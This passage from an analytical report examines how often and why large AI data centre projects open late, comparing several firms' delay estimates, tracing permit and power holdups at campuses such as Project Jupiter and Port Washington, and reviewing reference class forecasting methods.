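| Ansar and colleagues, for Oxford and Marex | Announced capacity in several regions | Not powered on the original timeline | 35–50% on time in the paper, but 35–50% late in the press release |
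| Foresight, quoted by Fierce Network | Data centre projects in its private data | Apparently any delay | Nine in ten late, by 34% on average |
| Bernstein, relayed by Hindustan Times | Planned US projects | Not a measure of delay | About 35% of the pipeline credible |

The rows measure different things, and they aren't independent. Two come from Ansar, whose Oxford paper cites Sightline. Most of these firms also profit from doubts about announced dates, because they sell ways to check or improve those dates. SemiAnalysis sells a rival data set, so it gains if the others look careless.

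### Sightline's forecast

In February 2026 Sightline was tracking 777 large data centres announced since 2024, totalling 190 gigawatts. Developers planned to open about 140 of them, totalling 16 gigawatts, in 2026. Of those 16 gigawatts, about 5 were under construction and the other 11 showed no visible progress, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. According to Wang, 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed. She wrote that "it wouldn't be surprising" if 30% to 50% were delayed in 2026. Her range is a judgement based partly on the previous year, but many headlines presented it as a count of late sites.

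Wang's range of 30% to 50% late is lower than her construction figures suggest. If only the 5 gigawatts under construction opened in 2026, 69% of the planned capacity would be late. To reduce that share to 50%, developers would have to build and open another 3 gigawatts, with no visible construction so far, in about ten months. To reduce it to 30%, they would need 6.2 gigawatts instead of 3. Neither is likely at normal building speeds, so either more than half of the planned capacity would be late or Sightline had missed some construction.

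Even if half of the 16 gigawatts slipped, the remaining 8 would beat the annual record by about a third. Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts of openings in 2025, the most in any year so far, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*.

The figures became less precise as others repeated them. Latitude Media gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects due in 2025, while Wang gives it as a share of capacity. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline using both versions. The two percentages would match only if the late projects were of average size. Sightline changed its name to Currence in June. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, repeated the February figures of 777 projects and 16 gigawatts under the new name, so the article is not a second count.

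CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reports Sightline data showing that only 6.3 of the 21.5 gigawatts due in 2027 were under construction by April 2026. Because builds take 12 to 18 months, a developer could start a project in the summer of 2026 and still open it by the end of 2027. Most of the projects that had not started were therefore not yet late, though the small share under construction was a warning sign.

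### Late compared with which date?

SynMax's analysts look for land clearing and foundation work in satellite images, then check this against permits, company statements and interviews. When progress is slow, they predict that a site will open late without waiting for the promised date to pass. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy denied that their sites were behind schedule. Both sides could be right if the companies were measuring against a revised plan.

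SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* defines a delay as the gap between actual progress and either the date a company gave its investors or the date tracked by Industrial Info Resources, a data firm. According to the two firms' partnership announcement, Industrial Info Resources checks its records with contractors and plant managers and updates them as projects advance. If those updates include the opening date, a project can look on time in the database even though it is late by the date given to investors.

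Foresight's estimate is the most useful of the five for planning a single project because it includes the length of the delay. With a 34% overrun, a 24-month build takes about 32 months. The 34% is close to the average overruns in Flyvbjerg's database of 32% for buildings and 36% for fossil-fuel plants. But Foresight's data came from private equity firms that finance data centres, and Ansar's interview doesn't give the number of projects, their size or the baseline. If the 34% covers only the late projects, the average overrun for all projects is about 31%.

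Foresight found nine in ten projects late while Sightline found about a quarter late in 2025, partly because Sightline's figure leaves out delays that end within the planned year. A data centre due in March that opens in October is seven months late but still opens in the planned year. If due dates were spread evenly over the year and nine in ten projects were eight months late, 60% would miss the end of the year. That is more than twice Sightline's 26%, so this can't explain the whole difference. Most delays may have been much shorter than the average, or Sightline may have measured delays against due dates that were set later.

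### The Oxford and Marex method

Ansar has helped build reference classes for dams and railways, but didn't use one in the paper with Marex. A reference class forecast would need the promised and actual opening dates of many individual data centres. Ansar and colleagues instead compared the total capacity expected in four markets with the total delivered, using figures from property firms.

| Market | Expected | Delivered | Ratio | Weakness |
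|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main North American markets, 2024 | Over 3,000 MW | 1,749 MW | 58% | Expected figure is construction activity, not capacity due in 2024 |
| Five main European cities, 2024 | 467 MW | 244 MW | 52% | Deliveries cover only nine months |
| Europe, 2024–2025 | 937 MW | 655 MW | 70% | The two figures appear to cover different years |
| Asia-Pacific, 2024 | About 4,200 MW | 1,600 MW | 38% | Expected figure is a six-year average |

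These weaknesses make the gaps look larger than they were. If data centres take two years to build and builders start them at a steady pace, half of the capacity under construction should open in any one year. Builders in North America opened 58%, which would be normal under those assumptions. In the five European cities, if openings had continued at the same pace for the last three months, the year's total would have reached 325 megawatts, or 70% of the forecast.

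The Asian figure comes from a projection that capacity will grow from 32 to 57 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, an average of 4.2 gigawatts a year. If capacity instead grew by a constant percentage each year, the first year would add about 3.2 gigawatts, and the ratio would rise to 50%. The projection was also made in 2026, so nobody had promised 4.2 gigawatts for 2024.

The paper fairly calls these comparisons illustrative, but it concludes much more firmly that 35% to 50% of announced capacity arrives on its original timeline. It doesn't show how it derived that range from the four markets, three of which had ratios above 50%. The Oxford Smith School's headline, *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), reversed the result. The paper's range implies that 50% to 65% of capacity is late, so a reader of the headline could underestimate the paper's figure for late capacity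 by up to 30 percentage points.

The paper's more original claim is that commodity prices reflect announced capacity instead of delivered capacity. An 80-megawatt Microsoft data centre in Chicago used about 2,100 tonnes of copper, or 26 tonnes per megawatt. At that rate, the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 would need about 420,000 tonnes. If half the capacity slipped, copper suppliers who had prepared for all of it would have about 210,000 tonnes too much that year, and the price could fall. Some of that demand would return when the late projects opened.

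This could happen, but the paper doesn't show that it is happening. For copper, it compares the roughly 300,000 tonnes a year expected by the late 2020s with the 100,000 to 150,000 tonnes used in 2023–2025. Demand is expected to rise, so the difference isn't a forecasting error. Transformers cost two to three times as much as before 2020, but a real shortage would also raise their price. A better test would be whether prices fall when large projects slip. Marex sells hedging services, which are more attractive to clients who believe that prices are wrong.

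Ansar and colleagues also present the opposing case. Cash-rich cloud companies can afford to wait, and slow construction may prevent a glut by giving demand time to catch up. Shale gas and solar power also fell behind early expectations before growing quickly.

### SemiAnalysis and the denominator

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced the claim to a Bloomberg article of 1 April. The article cited Sightline's estimate that about 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity were due in the United States in 2026, of which 5 were under construction. Other outlets then wrote that half of all data centres were cancelled or delayed.

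They object mainly to the denominator, the total from which the late share is calculated. They argue that Sightline's list leaves out many ordinary data centres and overrepresents large, speculative projects by inexperienced developers. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work there. Another planned only 50 megawatts for 2026 at a 1.2-gigawatt site, but some public estimates listed the whole site as due that year. SemiAnalysis leaves such projects out of its near-term forecast until they have at least two of land, a power source and permits.

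The same forecast can make most planned data centres seem likely to succeed or nearly all seem likely to fail, depending on the total it is compared with. The asset manager Janus Henderson expects about 85 gigawatts of new data centre power capacity to open by 2030. That is roughly 60% of the capacity for which utilities have signed or committed, but only about 10% of the pipeline quoted in the financial press.

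Requests for grid connections are the least reliable denominator, because developers often file several for one project. Oxford Economics reports 44 gigawatts of requests in Australia, nearly as much as the world's data centres used on average in 2024. Requests unlikely to go ahead make up almost 90% of the gap between the total requested and the power the data centres are expected to draw.

SemiAnalysis and Sightline agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Knuhtsen and colleagues accuse their rivals of using AI tools that take press releases at face value, but Wang had separated out the 11 gigawatts without visible construction and doubted that they would open on time. The two firms disagree about how much capacity was under construction. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. The firms also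 disagree about whether missing an unrealistic announced date counts as a delay. It does if delay is measured from the announcement, but if it is measured from an investment decision, there may be no date to miss.

SemiAnalysis cites the stability of its forecast as evidence of its accuracy. In six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for capacity that large North American cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for capacity built for tenants. But a stable forecast can be wrong, and it can hide delays if other projects open early or developers add new ones. Bottlenecks can also keep a forecast stable while the industry grows quickly. In June 2026, IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) left its outlook for data centre demand in 2030 close to the previous year's because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply.

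### How one pipeline can support both claims

Suppose developers have announced 19 gigawatts of data centre capacity for a given year. Projects with permits, power and equipment account for 11 gigawatts, and the other 8 have only been announced. A careful forecaster excludes those 8 and expects 1 of the remaining 11 gigawatts to be delayed.

| | Announced | Forecast | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious projects | 11 GW | 10 GW | 9.5 GW |
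| Press releases only | 8 GW | 0 GW | 0 GW |
| Total | 19 GW | 10 GW | 9.5 GW |

Half of the announced capacity is late, since only 9.5 of 19 gigawatts opened. The forecaster can truthfully say that 95% of the forecast capacity opened, but that figure would look just as good if the forecaster had expected many more delays from the start. Neither percentage would help an investor in a serious project, who needs to know that 1.5 of 11 gigawatts of such projects, or about 14%, were late.

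Someone forecasting the world's supply of compute mainly needs to know the total capacity that will open, so a good forecast of 9.5 gigawatts is enough. But a utility deciding whether to build a power plant for one customer needs to know which row that customer belongs in.

### What had opened by late 2026

The estimates concern capacity open by 31 December, so they can't be fully tested until the year is over. Wang's range was too optimistic if less than 8 of Sightline's 16 gigawatts have opened by then, and too pessimistic if more than 11.2 have. Outsiders will struggle to check the result, because Sightline and SemiAnalysis reserve their full project data for paying clients.

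The partial evidence favours SemiAnalysis on how much was under construction. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, Abilene and Fairwater Wisconsin added almost 2 gigawatts of IT power between the start of the year and November. If Sightline's figure of 5 gigawatts were right, these three campuses would have made up about 40% of the capacity being built worldwide for 2026. This is possible but seems unlikely, because many other cloud companies and developers were also building.

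The five campuses in Epoch AI's November 2025 projections also show why totals can look better than individual projects. Two missed the gigawatt projected for each, but a year later the five together had about 5.7 gigawatts of facility power, because Colossus 2 had grown well past a gigawatt. Epoch had not predicted that the campuses would stop growing at a gigawatt, so the total doesn't show that its forecast was accurate.

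SynMax's later analysis is more mixed. It found several projects ahead of their public dates for the next few quarters, which fits SemiAnalysis's view of 2026, but also about 4.5 gigawatts deferred to late 2027. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead, whereas many of those due in late 2027 had not done so at the same stage. Sightline's warning may therefore prove more accurate for 2027 than for 2026.

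Delays also affect established builders. Latitude Media reports that QTS, which publishes the status of its projects, had announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024. About a quarter of that capacity was still under construction after the end of 2025, when it was due. Sightline's figure for all projects is about the same, although Wang thought delays were worst among smaller and newer companies.

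### Delay, cancellation and refusal

Many counts of delayed data centres also include projects that may never open. RegLayer, which sells information about regulation, found at least 47 large US data centre projects "delayed, withdrawn or blocked" in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. How much capacity is lost depends on how many of these were only delayed. Much of the blocked capacity may never be built, although a developer who is refused permission can appeal, change the design or move elsewhere instead of giving up.

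Cancellations are hard to count because developers rarely announce them. In February Sightline knew of only nine. In June its founders, Zou and Taylor, estimated in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that about half of announced US capacity would never be built. Both figures can be right if most cancellations are never made public. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports Wang's view that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project will not be built. Some of the capacity that forecasters now count as late will therefore never open.

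A cancelled site doesn't always mean lost capacity. Developers often announce several sites for the same project and see which gets permits and power first. If a company proposes four sites and builds on one, 75% of its proposals fail but all of its planned capacity opens. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that developers also withdraw plans before a vote they expect to lose and try a county more likely to approve them.

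Refusals have so far affected projects planned for later years more than those due in 2026. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills for a moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects. Four Indiana counties had passed moratoriums, but none of them had a data centre. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, and developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of capacity there anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded in June that moratoriums mostly affected places unimportant for data centres or projects too early in development to open in 2026.

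The pause in Texas is harder to dismiss. In August the state's governor paused data centre connection requests for an audit. Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026) says this put 20% of the national pipeline on hold. Many of those requests were probably speculative, since by April the Texas grid operator had more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, mostly data centres, almost five times the state's record electricity demand. The audit could help serious developers by removing duplicate requests, but until it ends it also delays some projects that would otherwise have gone ahead.

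## How individual AI campuses fell behind

Five campuses have histories detailed enough to trace the steps that made them late, which a forecaster can't learn from the percentage of data centres that are late. Analysts wrote about most of these campuses because they had fallen behind, so the five cases can't be used to estimate how common delays are.

### Project Jupiter, New Mexico

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter, a campus of four large buildings near the Mexican border, for OpenAI. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace its early history through official filings. The public schedule had the campus operating in the last quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. In October, more than 4,000 people were working there, and the buildings were nearly complete but had no electricity, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project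 Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

The developers first planned two gas turbine plants on the site and applied for a separate air permit for each. A plant that can emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year faces stricter rules, and the developers asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the regulators extended their review to July and ordered a hearing. The developers hadn't secured all their turbines either. One application listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase".

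Oracle still backed these permits in early March. *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*, by Oracle executive Pitcock (2026), described the company's letter of support to the regulators. Eight weeks later, Oracle (2026) announced that it would instead use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The change cut expected nitrogen oxide emissions to about 37 tons a year but required a new permit application.

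The new application also had problems. New Mexico's supreme court paused the review for almost a month after environmental groups complained of a lack of due process and the hearing officer resigned. In emails that became public in October, the regulators said updated modelling had doubled the predicted pollutant concentrations. Oracle then changed the design again to cut permitted emissions by about 35%. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that in early November the regulators and developers jointly asked to cancel the hearing planned for 7 December. The regulators couldn't say how long their review would take.

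The fuel cell maker, Bloom Energy, estimated the plant's emissions by testing a single 65-kilowatt cell and multiplying the result by 37,800. Multiplying leaves the percentage error unchanged, so a 10% error for one cell is a 10% error for the whole plant. This weakens the objection from a lawyer for an opposing environmental group, who argued that the method could magnify a small mistake almost 40,000-fold. A better objection is that one cell may not be typical of thousands, especially as they age.

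The pipeline that would supply gas to the fuel cells has had its own delays. Transwestern, the pipeline company, had agreed to deliver gas from 15 August 2026 and in January asked federal regulators for fast approval. In March the state land office refused to let the line cross state land. In April federal staff objected that the state's historic preservation office hadn't signed off. Transwestern couldn't fix this by the deadline, so the regulators opened a full review in May. The state land commissioner refused again in July, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). Transwestern has since moved the opening to 1 February 2027 (The Next Web, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In October New Mexico's attorney general told the federal regulators that their environmental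 review was inadequate.

In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice over the energy delays (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Such a notice invokes a contract clause that can excuse a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Oracle said it was still keeping its planned start date (정, 2026, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*).

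Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Oracle may truck in gas at about four times the price of pipeline gas. Oracle already trucks gas to a site near Salt Lake City. The price alone wouldn't rule this out. The planned pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is about a million British thermal units). If pipeline gas costs $3 per dekatherm, replacing all of it with trucked gas would add about $108 million a month. Bloom says the campus will use only 1,600 megawatts of its fuel cell capacity, and dividing by 1.4 gives about 1,140 megawatts of IT power. At the lowest of the rental rates used earlier for Colossus 2, opening that much capacity a month sooner is worth about $820 million. The harder problems are finding enough trucks and getting the air permit that the developers need to build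 the fuel cell plant.

In June, SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Knuhtsen and colleagues' article, forecast first power in 2029, at least 18 months after Oracle's date. Transwestern had by then told regulators that no workable route avoided state land. The federal review has moved forward since June, so the pipeline could well be finished before 2029, but Oracle's date still looks very hard to meet. In October the site of the fuel cell plant was empty except for a truck carrying samples. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has said she will pause large data centre development on her first day in office. The developers are negotiating with the local utility for a backup supply, so Oracle might start a small part of the campus on grid power and claim an opening in 2027 while the rest waited for the pipeline.

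### Port Washington, Wisconsin

The developer Vantage is building a four-building campus for Oracle in Port Washington, with 902 megawatts of IT power and 1.3 gigawatts in total. Two buildings had walls and roofs by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *‘A meaningful risk’*. The transmission lines and substations that will connect the campus to the grid are delayed.

American Transmission Company (ATC), the utility responsible, applied to the state's Public Service Commission in September 2025. Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board* (2026) reports that ATC hoped to start building in May 2026 and to serve the campus by December 2027. The commission accepted the application as complete in December 2025. ATC then filed or refiled 564 documents, changing routes and adding temporary lines. In August 2026 the commission withdrew its acceptance, apparently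 for the first time in its history, and ATC had to apply again.

ATC called its revisions routine and pointed to a solar farm that the commission had approved even though its changes were larger and came later. The commissioners answered that neither their staff nor the public could properly review plans that kept changing. They also had a December 2026 deadline, and TechRadar reports that missing it could have meant approval by default.

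ATC had already used up most of the slack in its plan. Schulz (2026) reports in *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan* that by summer ATC expected to start building in December 2026, seven months later than it had first hoped, but had not moved the completion date. That left 12 months for work originally scheduled to take 19. The estimated cost had also risen from just over $1.3 billion to as much as $1.7 billion.

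ATC refiled in mid-September 2026. If the new review runs long, TechRadar expects partial power around June 2028 and the full 1.3 gigawatts around April 2029. Delaying the original plan by the year ATC lost would put full power in December 2028, only four months earlier than that forecast. Vantage had asked for about 310 megawatts during 2027, so even partial power would arrive at least five months late.

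The second application may go more smoothly. ATC dropped one of the disputed corridors, and its preferred route now mostly follows existing power lines. A lawyer for local landowners, quoted in TMJ4's *'We won't stop fighting'*, gave ATC and Vantage some credit for this. Landowners along the alternate route still oppose it.

### New Jersey and Denton, Texas

The developer DataOne is building a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey for Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips. DataOne had never built a data centre in the United States. In March 2025 it promised the first 50 megawatts in four months, using precast walls and prefabricated equipment.

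| Date | Promised | Delivered, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25 MW | None |
| September 2025 | 50 MW | None |
| October 2025 | – | About 25 MW |
| December 2025 | 100 MW | About 25 MW |
| January or February 2026 | – | 50 MW |

The promises that gave a date were looser than the four-month promise, allowing six months, until September, for the first 50 megawatts. DataOne needed 10 or 11 months, which overran the four-month promise by 150% to 175% and the September date by 67% to 83%. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added about two months. The shell went up quickly, but installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer. In September 2025 a DataOne executive said the full 50 megawatts would be ready very soon, but satellite images showed only enough chillers for 25 megawatts.

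SemiAnalysis nevertheless considers 10 or 11 months very fast. Adding the 34% average overrun in Foresight's data to the promised four months would have given a forecast of a little over five months for the phase, about half the actual time. The average is a useful correction only when the original schedule is roughly as realistic as those in the reference class.

Core Scientific, a cryptocurrency miner that now also houses AI chips, was preparing a site at Denton for the cloud company CoreWeave. In late 2024, it told investors it would begin handing over its CoreWeave sites by mid-2025. A few months later, it announced a 70-megawatt expansion at Denton and mentioned permit problems it had since resolved. It also had to redesign the infrastructure for Nvidia's GB200 systems, which had their own design problems. Its new target was to deliver 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025.

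By summer the company was also blaming weather and construction for delays. On 29 October 2025, several buildings at Denton still had no chillers, and SemiAnalysis concluded that the company would miss its target. SemiAnalysis also guessed that a transformer had exploded there. The causes overlapped, so nobody outside the company can say how many months each one added. CoreWeave's expansion and its choice of chips probably caused some of the delay, and a more experienced builder would still have faced both.

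### Shackelford County, Texas

The Shackelford County campus, which Oracle will equip for OpenAI, is supposed to have ten buildings and 1.4 gigawatts, with delivery in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that in early April 2026, SynMax's satellite images showed six cleared plots and signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. Construction executives complained of a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters.

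OpenAI and Oracle replied that their sites were on schedule. The images contradict them if the promised date was for the whole campus, because nobody could build nine more data centres from bare ground in nine months. But the companies might have been right if the date was for the first building. The first two buildings at Abilene, in the same part of Texas, took about a year, so a building on which work had recently started as of April 2026 could plausibly open between late 2026 and spring 2027.

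According to The American Bazaar, Bloomberg had earlier reported that Oracle would finish data centres for OpenAI in 2028 instead of 2027 because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied this and said it had agreed the delivery dates with OpenAI. Those dates aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether Oracle is meeting them.

### Months in construction, years in permits

| Campus | First promise | Actual or latest estimate | Delay | What held it up |
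|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, first 50 MW | July 2025 | January or February 2026 | 6–7 months | Late equipment, slow installation |
| Denton and other CoreWeave sites | First handover by mid-2025 | Not finished by late October 2025 | At least 4 months | Permits, redesign, weather |
| Shackelford County | Second half of 2026 | 2027 (SynMax), or on time (Oracle) | Disputed | Slow construction, too few workers |
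| Port Washington, full power | December 2027 | April 2029 if the review is long | 16 months | Transmission review |
| Project Jupiter | Late 2026 | First half of 2027 (Oracle) or 2029 (SemiAnalysis) | A few months, or over 2 years | Air permit, gas pipeline |

Construction problems delayed these sites by months, while disputes over power and permits could delay them by more than a year. This comparison is rough because the longest delays are forecasts and the sites differ greatly in size. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a builder with a late supplier can often open half a building, as DataOne did, or hire more crews, but a developer without an air permit can't run even part of the power plant. A regulator who restarts a review may also undo a year of progress.

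In percentage terms, New Jersey's overrun is far larger than Port Washington's. It is at least 150% against the four-month promise, while Port Washington's would be about 60% measured from ATC's first application. But the Port Washington delay would last more than twice as long and affect many times as much capacity.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project but delays it by months. Their own forecast for Project Jupiter implies a delay of years. Opponents there collected thousands of comments, went to court and found allies among elected officials. One group, the New Mexico Environmental Law Center, is also suing the county over the meeting where the county approved $165 billion in bonds for the project, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026).

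The applicants made their opponents' work easier by repeatedly changing their plans. Oracle replaced an entire power plant in its proposal and then revised the replacement, and ATC kept redrawing its routes. Critics in both states called the plans a "moving target", and the head of the Wisconsin commission used almost the same words. Filing early may lose more time than it saves if the design isn't settled. If ATC had spent six more months on its plans and filed the final version in March 2026, it would still have been six months ahead of its actual timeline.

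### Lead times for transformers and turbines

Waiting for a large transformer or turbine was not clearly the main problem at any of the five campuses, but it may well be at new ones. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported most of the wait times below in June 2026. The wait time for jet-engine turbines comes from Tom's Hardware, and the one for larger turbines comes from Cleanview.

| Item | Wait |
|---|---|
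| Main equipment lines at GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | Booked for 3 to 4 years |
| Tap-changer bushings, a small part that large transformers need | 3 to 5 years |
| Most other critical electrical equipment | Over a year |
| Gas turbines based on jet engines | 2025 orders due between 2028 and 2030 |
| Larger, more efficient gas turbines | Up to 7 years |
| Grid connection in several large cities | 7 to 10 years |

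A long lead time delays a campus only if the developer orders the equipment too late to meet the planned opening date. Suppose a developer announces in January 2027 that a campus will open in January 2029, and the campus needs a transformer with a three-year wait. The campus will open a year late if the developer orders the transformer immediately, and 18 months late if the developer waits six months for a permit before ordering.

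Ordering power equipment before the permit arrives is often worth the risk. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold their place in line, which is $80 million to $120 million on an $800 million turbine order. If there is a 20% chance that regulators refuse the permit and the developer loses the whole deposit, the expected loss is $16 million to $24 million, well below the value of opening a large campus even one month sooner. The developer may also get some of the deposit back, because the manufacturer has other customers waiting.

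Large cloud companies often order transformers and switchgear before they have settled a building's design, and some buy from Chinese manufacturers. Newer developers with less cash have to join the queue later. Waits should eventually shorten as factories expand, but expansion takes two or three years. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in South Boston in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

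### Delays that would hit many campuses at once

Some of these problems are local. A landowner's objection in Wisconsin has no effect on a campus in Texas. The transformer shortage affects every project, but when one loses its place in the queue, another takes it.

A fault in a new chip is different because nobody else gains from it. The GB200 problems that led to the redesign at Denton affected every builder preparing for the same systems. Labour shortages fall between these two cases. Builders in Abilene were already paying high wages and housing workers on site, and Shackelford County is close enough to compete for the same electricians.

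Difficulty raising money could be the most widespread cause of delay, at least among newer companies. In October 2026 CoreWeave's shares fell by 23.6% in a week, some data centre companies' bonds traded at distressed prices, and SB Energy postponed its stock market listing, according to 정. If lenders cut back, developers in different states with different power sources could all stop building in the same few months.

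Oracle is exposed to several risks at once because it is involved at Project Jupiter, Port Washington and Shackelford County, which together should use about 4.3 gigawatts. The campuses' known problems are mostly separate, so a problem at one doesn't delay the others. But Oracle can move chips from a delayed campus only if another of the three is ready.

New laws can also shorten waits at many sites at once. On 1 December 2026 Congress sent the President a bill that sets deadlines for federal environmental reviews and limits lawsuits against them (Greenberg Traurig, *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill*, 2026). The bill might help pipelines like Project Jupiter's, but it would probably do little for Jupiter's air permit or the Port Washington power lines, because state regulators decide those.

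## Forecasting a campus, and many campuses, from past projects

An AI campus is a set of large buildings, a power project and an IT installation, and its owner is usually a private company that wants it built quickly. Each description suggests a different reference class. The table shows when a campus promised in 24 months would open if its schedule overran by the average for each class.

| Treated as | Average schedule overrun | Forecast opening |
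|---|---|---|
| A transmission line | 8% | Month 26 |
| An urgent private project (Colossus 2 alone) | 10% to 29% | Month 26 to 31 |
| A large building | 32% | Month 32 |
| A data centre (Foresight's private data) | 34% | Month 32 |
| A fossil-fuel power plant | 36% | Month 33 |
| An IT project (1,471 projects, mostly public) | 55% | Month 37 |
| A British IT project | 78% | Month 43 |

The 78% figure comes from De Reyck and colleagues, who also report that British road projects finished 2% ahead of schedule on average. The latest forecast is 17 months after the earliest. This is the reference class problem. Every project belongs to many classes, and the statistics alone are not enough to choose between them. A developer seeking a loan and a sceptical lender could choose different classes for the same project, such as transmission lines for the developer and British IT for the lender.

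### How accurate the forecasts have been

In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers published between 2001 and 2025 and found mostly favourable results. Most of the tests were about cost.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large British transport projects approved after the UK made the method compulsory in 2003. These projects overran their budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% for earlier public projects. The British government had set budgets that it expected half of the projects to meet, and 62% did. American planners, who used a conventional simulation method, set budgets that they expected 70% of projects to meet, but only 53% of 68 projects did. If each British project had a 50% chance of meeting its budget, 62% or more of the 39 would do so about one time in ten, so the British budgets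 may have been set at the right level, but the American shortfall is too large to attribute to chance.

The fall from 38% to 5% needs careful interpretation because the 38% comes from an older study of 50 public projects. Adding an uplift to a budget also reduces the overrun even if the road costs the same to build. That is fine for a forecaster, who only wants an accurate estimate.

The method corrected the average, but individual projects remained hard to predict. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Their standard deviation was 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe one consequence, from a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasts would have stopped some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones, and the overall economic result would have been no better.

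Park found no improvement for privately financed projects, whose average overrun was 1% before the change and 9% after. She suggests that private investors had less reason to understate costs, so there was little to correct. The same might be true of a cloud company spending its own money, but the averages come from only 11 and 8 projects.

Fewer studies have tested forecasts of time. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that the method beat two common alternatives for both time and cost. But according to Cantarelli and colleagues, that study used data from a single construction project, and the method did better only when the past projects were similar enough. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, used 52 projects and found average improvements of 2 to 7 percentage points for time and 1 to 4 for cost. If those points are shares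 of the planned duration, the best result would bring a forecast for a 24-month campus less than two months closer to the actual duration.

The method can also fail completely. Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, followed a Danish project worth 23.6 billion kroner and concluded that the method had not made the estimates more accurate, because the people producing them were still biased. Sponsors can also cancel out the correction by deliberately understating their estimates. A developer who expects lenders to add 30% to any schedule can promise 18.5 months instead of 24, and the lenders' corrected forecast will then match the developer's original figure.

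### Choosing and combining classes

Servranckx and colleagues asked 76 project managers which properties, such as industry or size, make projects similar. Matching projects on one property improved time forecasts by 2.2 percentage points, and matching on five improved them by 6.9. Adding a sixth reduced the gain to 6.6, perhaps because too few similar projects were left. De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for the common claim that 20 to 30 projects are enough for a reference class.

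Forecasting is harder for fusion power plants because nobody has built one. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to base those forecasts on other projects of similar novelty and complexity. The same approach would put an AI campus with an untested cooling system in a different reference class from one that repeats a proven design, even if both have the same owner.

Instead of choosing one class, a forecaster can give more weight to the most similar past projects, or combine the class with an estimate based on the site itself. A simple Bayesian version weights each estimate by its precision:

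Combined forecast = (C / s² + I / t²) / (1 / s² + 1 / t²)

Here C is the forecast from the class, I is the forecast from the site, and s and t are their standard deviations. If the class gives 32 months with a standard deviation of 8, and engineers who have studied the site say 26 months with a standard deviation of 4, the combined forecast is 27.2 months. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent and average zero.

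The standard deviation of 4 months must come from the engineers' past errors, not from how confident they feel. If they claimed to be accurate to within a month and the forecaster used 1 month instead of 4, the engineers' estimate would get over 98% of the weight, leaving less than 2% for the outside view.

Combining methods has done well in the few tests available. In a simulation that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, a Bayesian combination had smaller errors than either forecast alone. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, found that a mix of reference classes and fixed contingencies worked better on 52 Australian road projects than fixed contingencies usually do. Estimating each component's risk separately did better still, though on a small sample of water projects. De Reyck and colleagues recommend combining the outside view with estimates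 of this kind once detailed plans exist.

### A forecast for one campus

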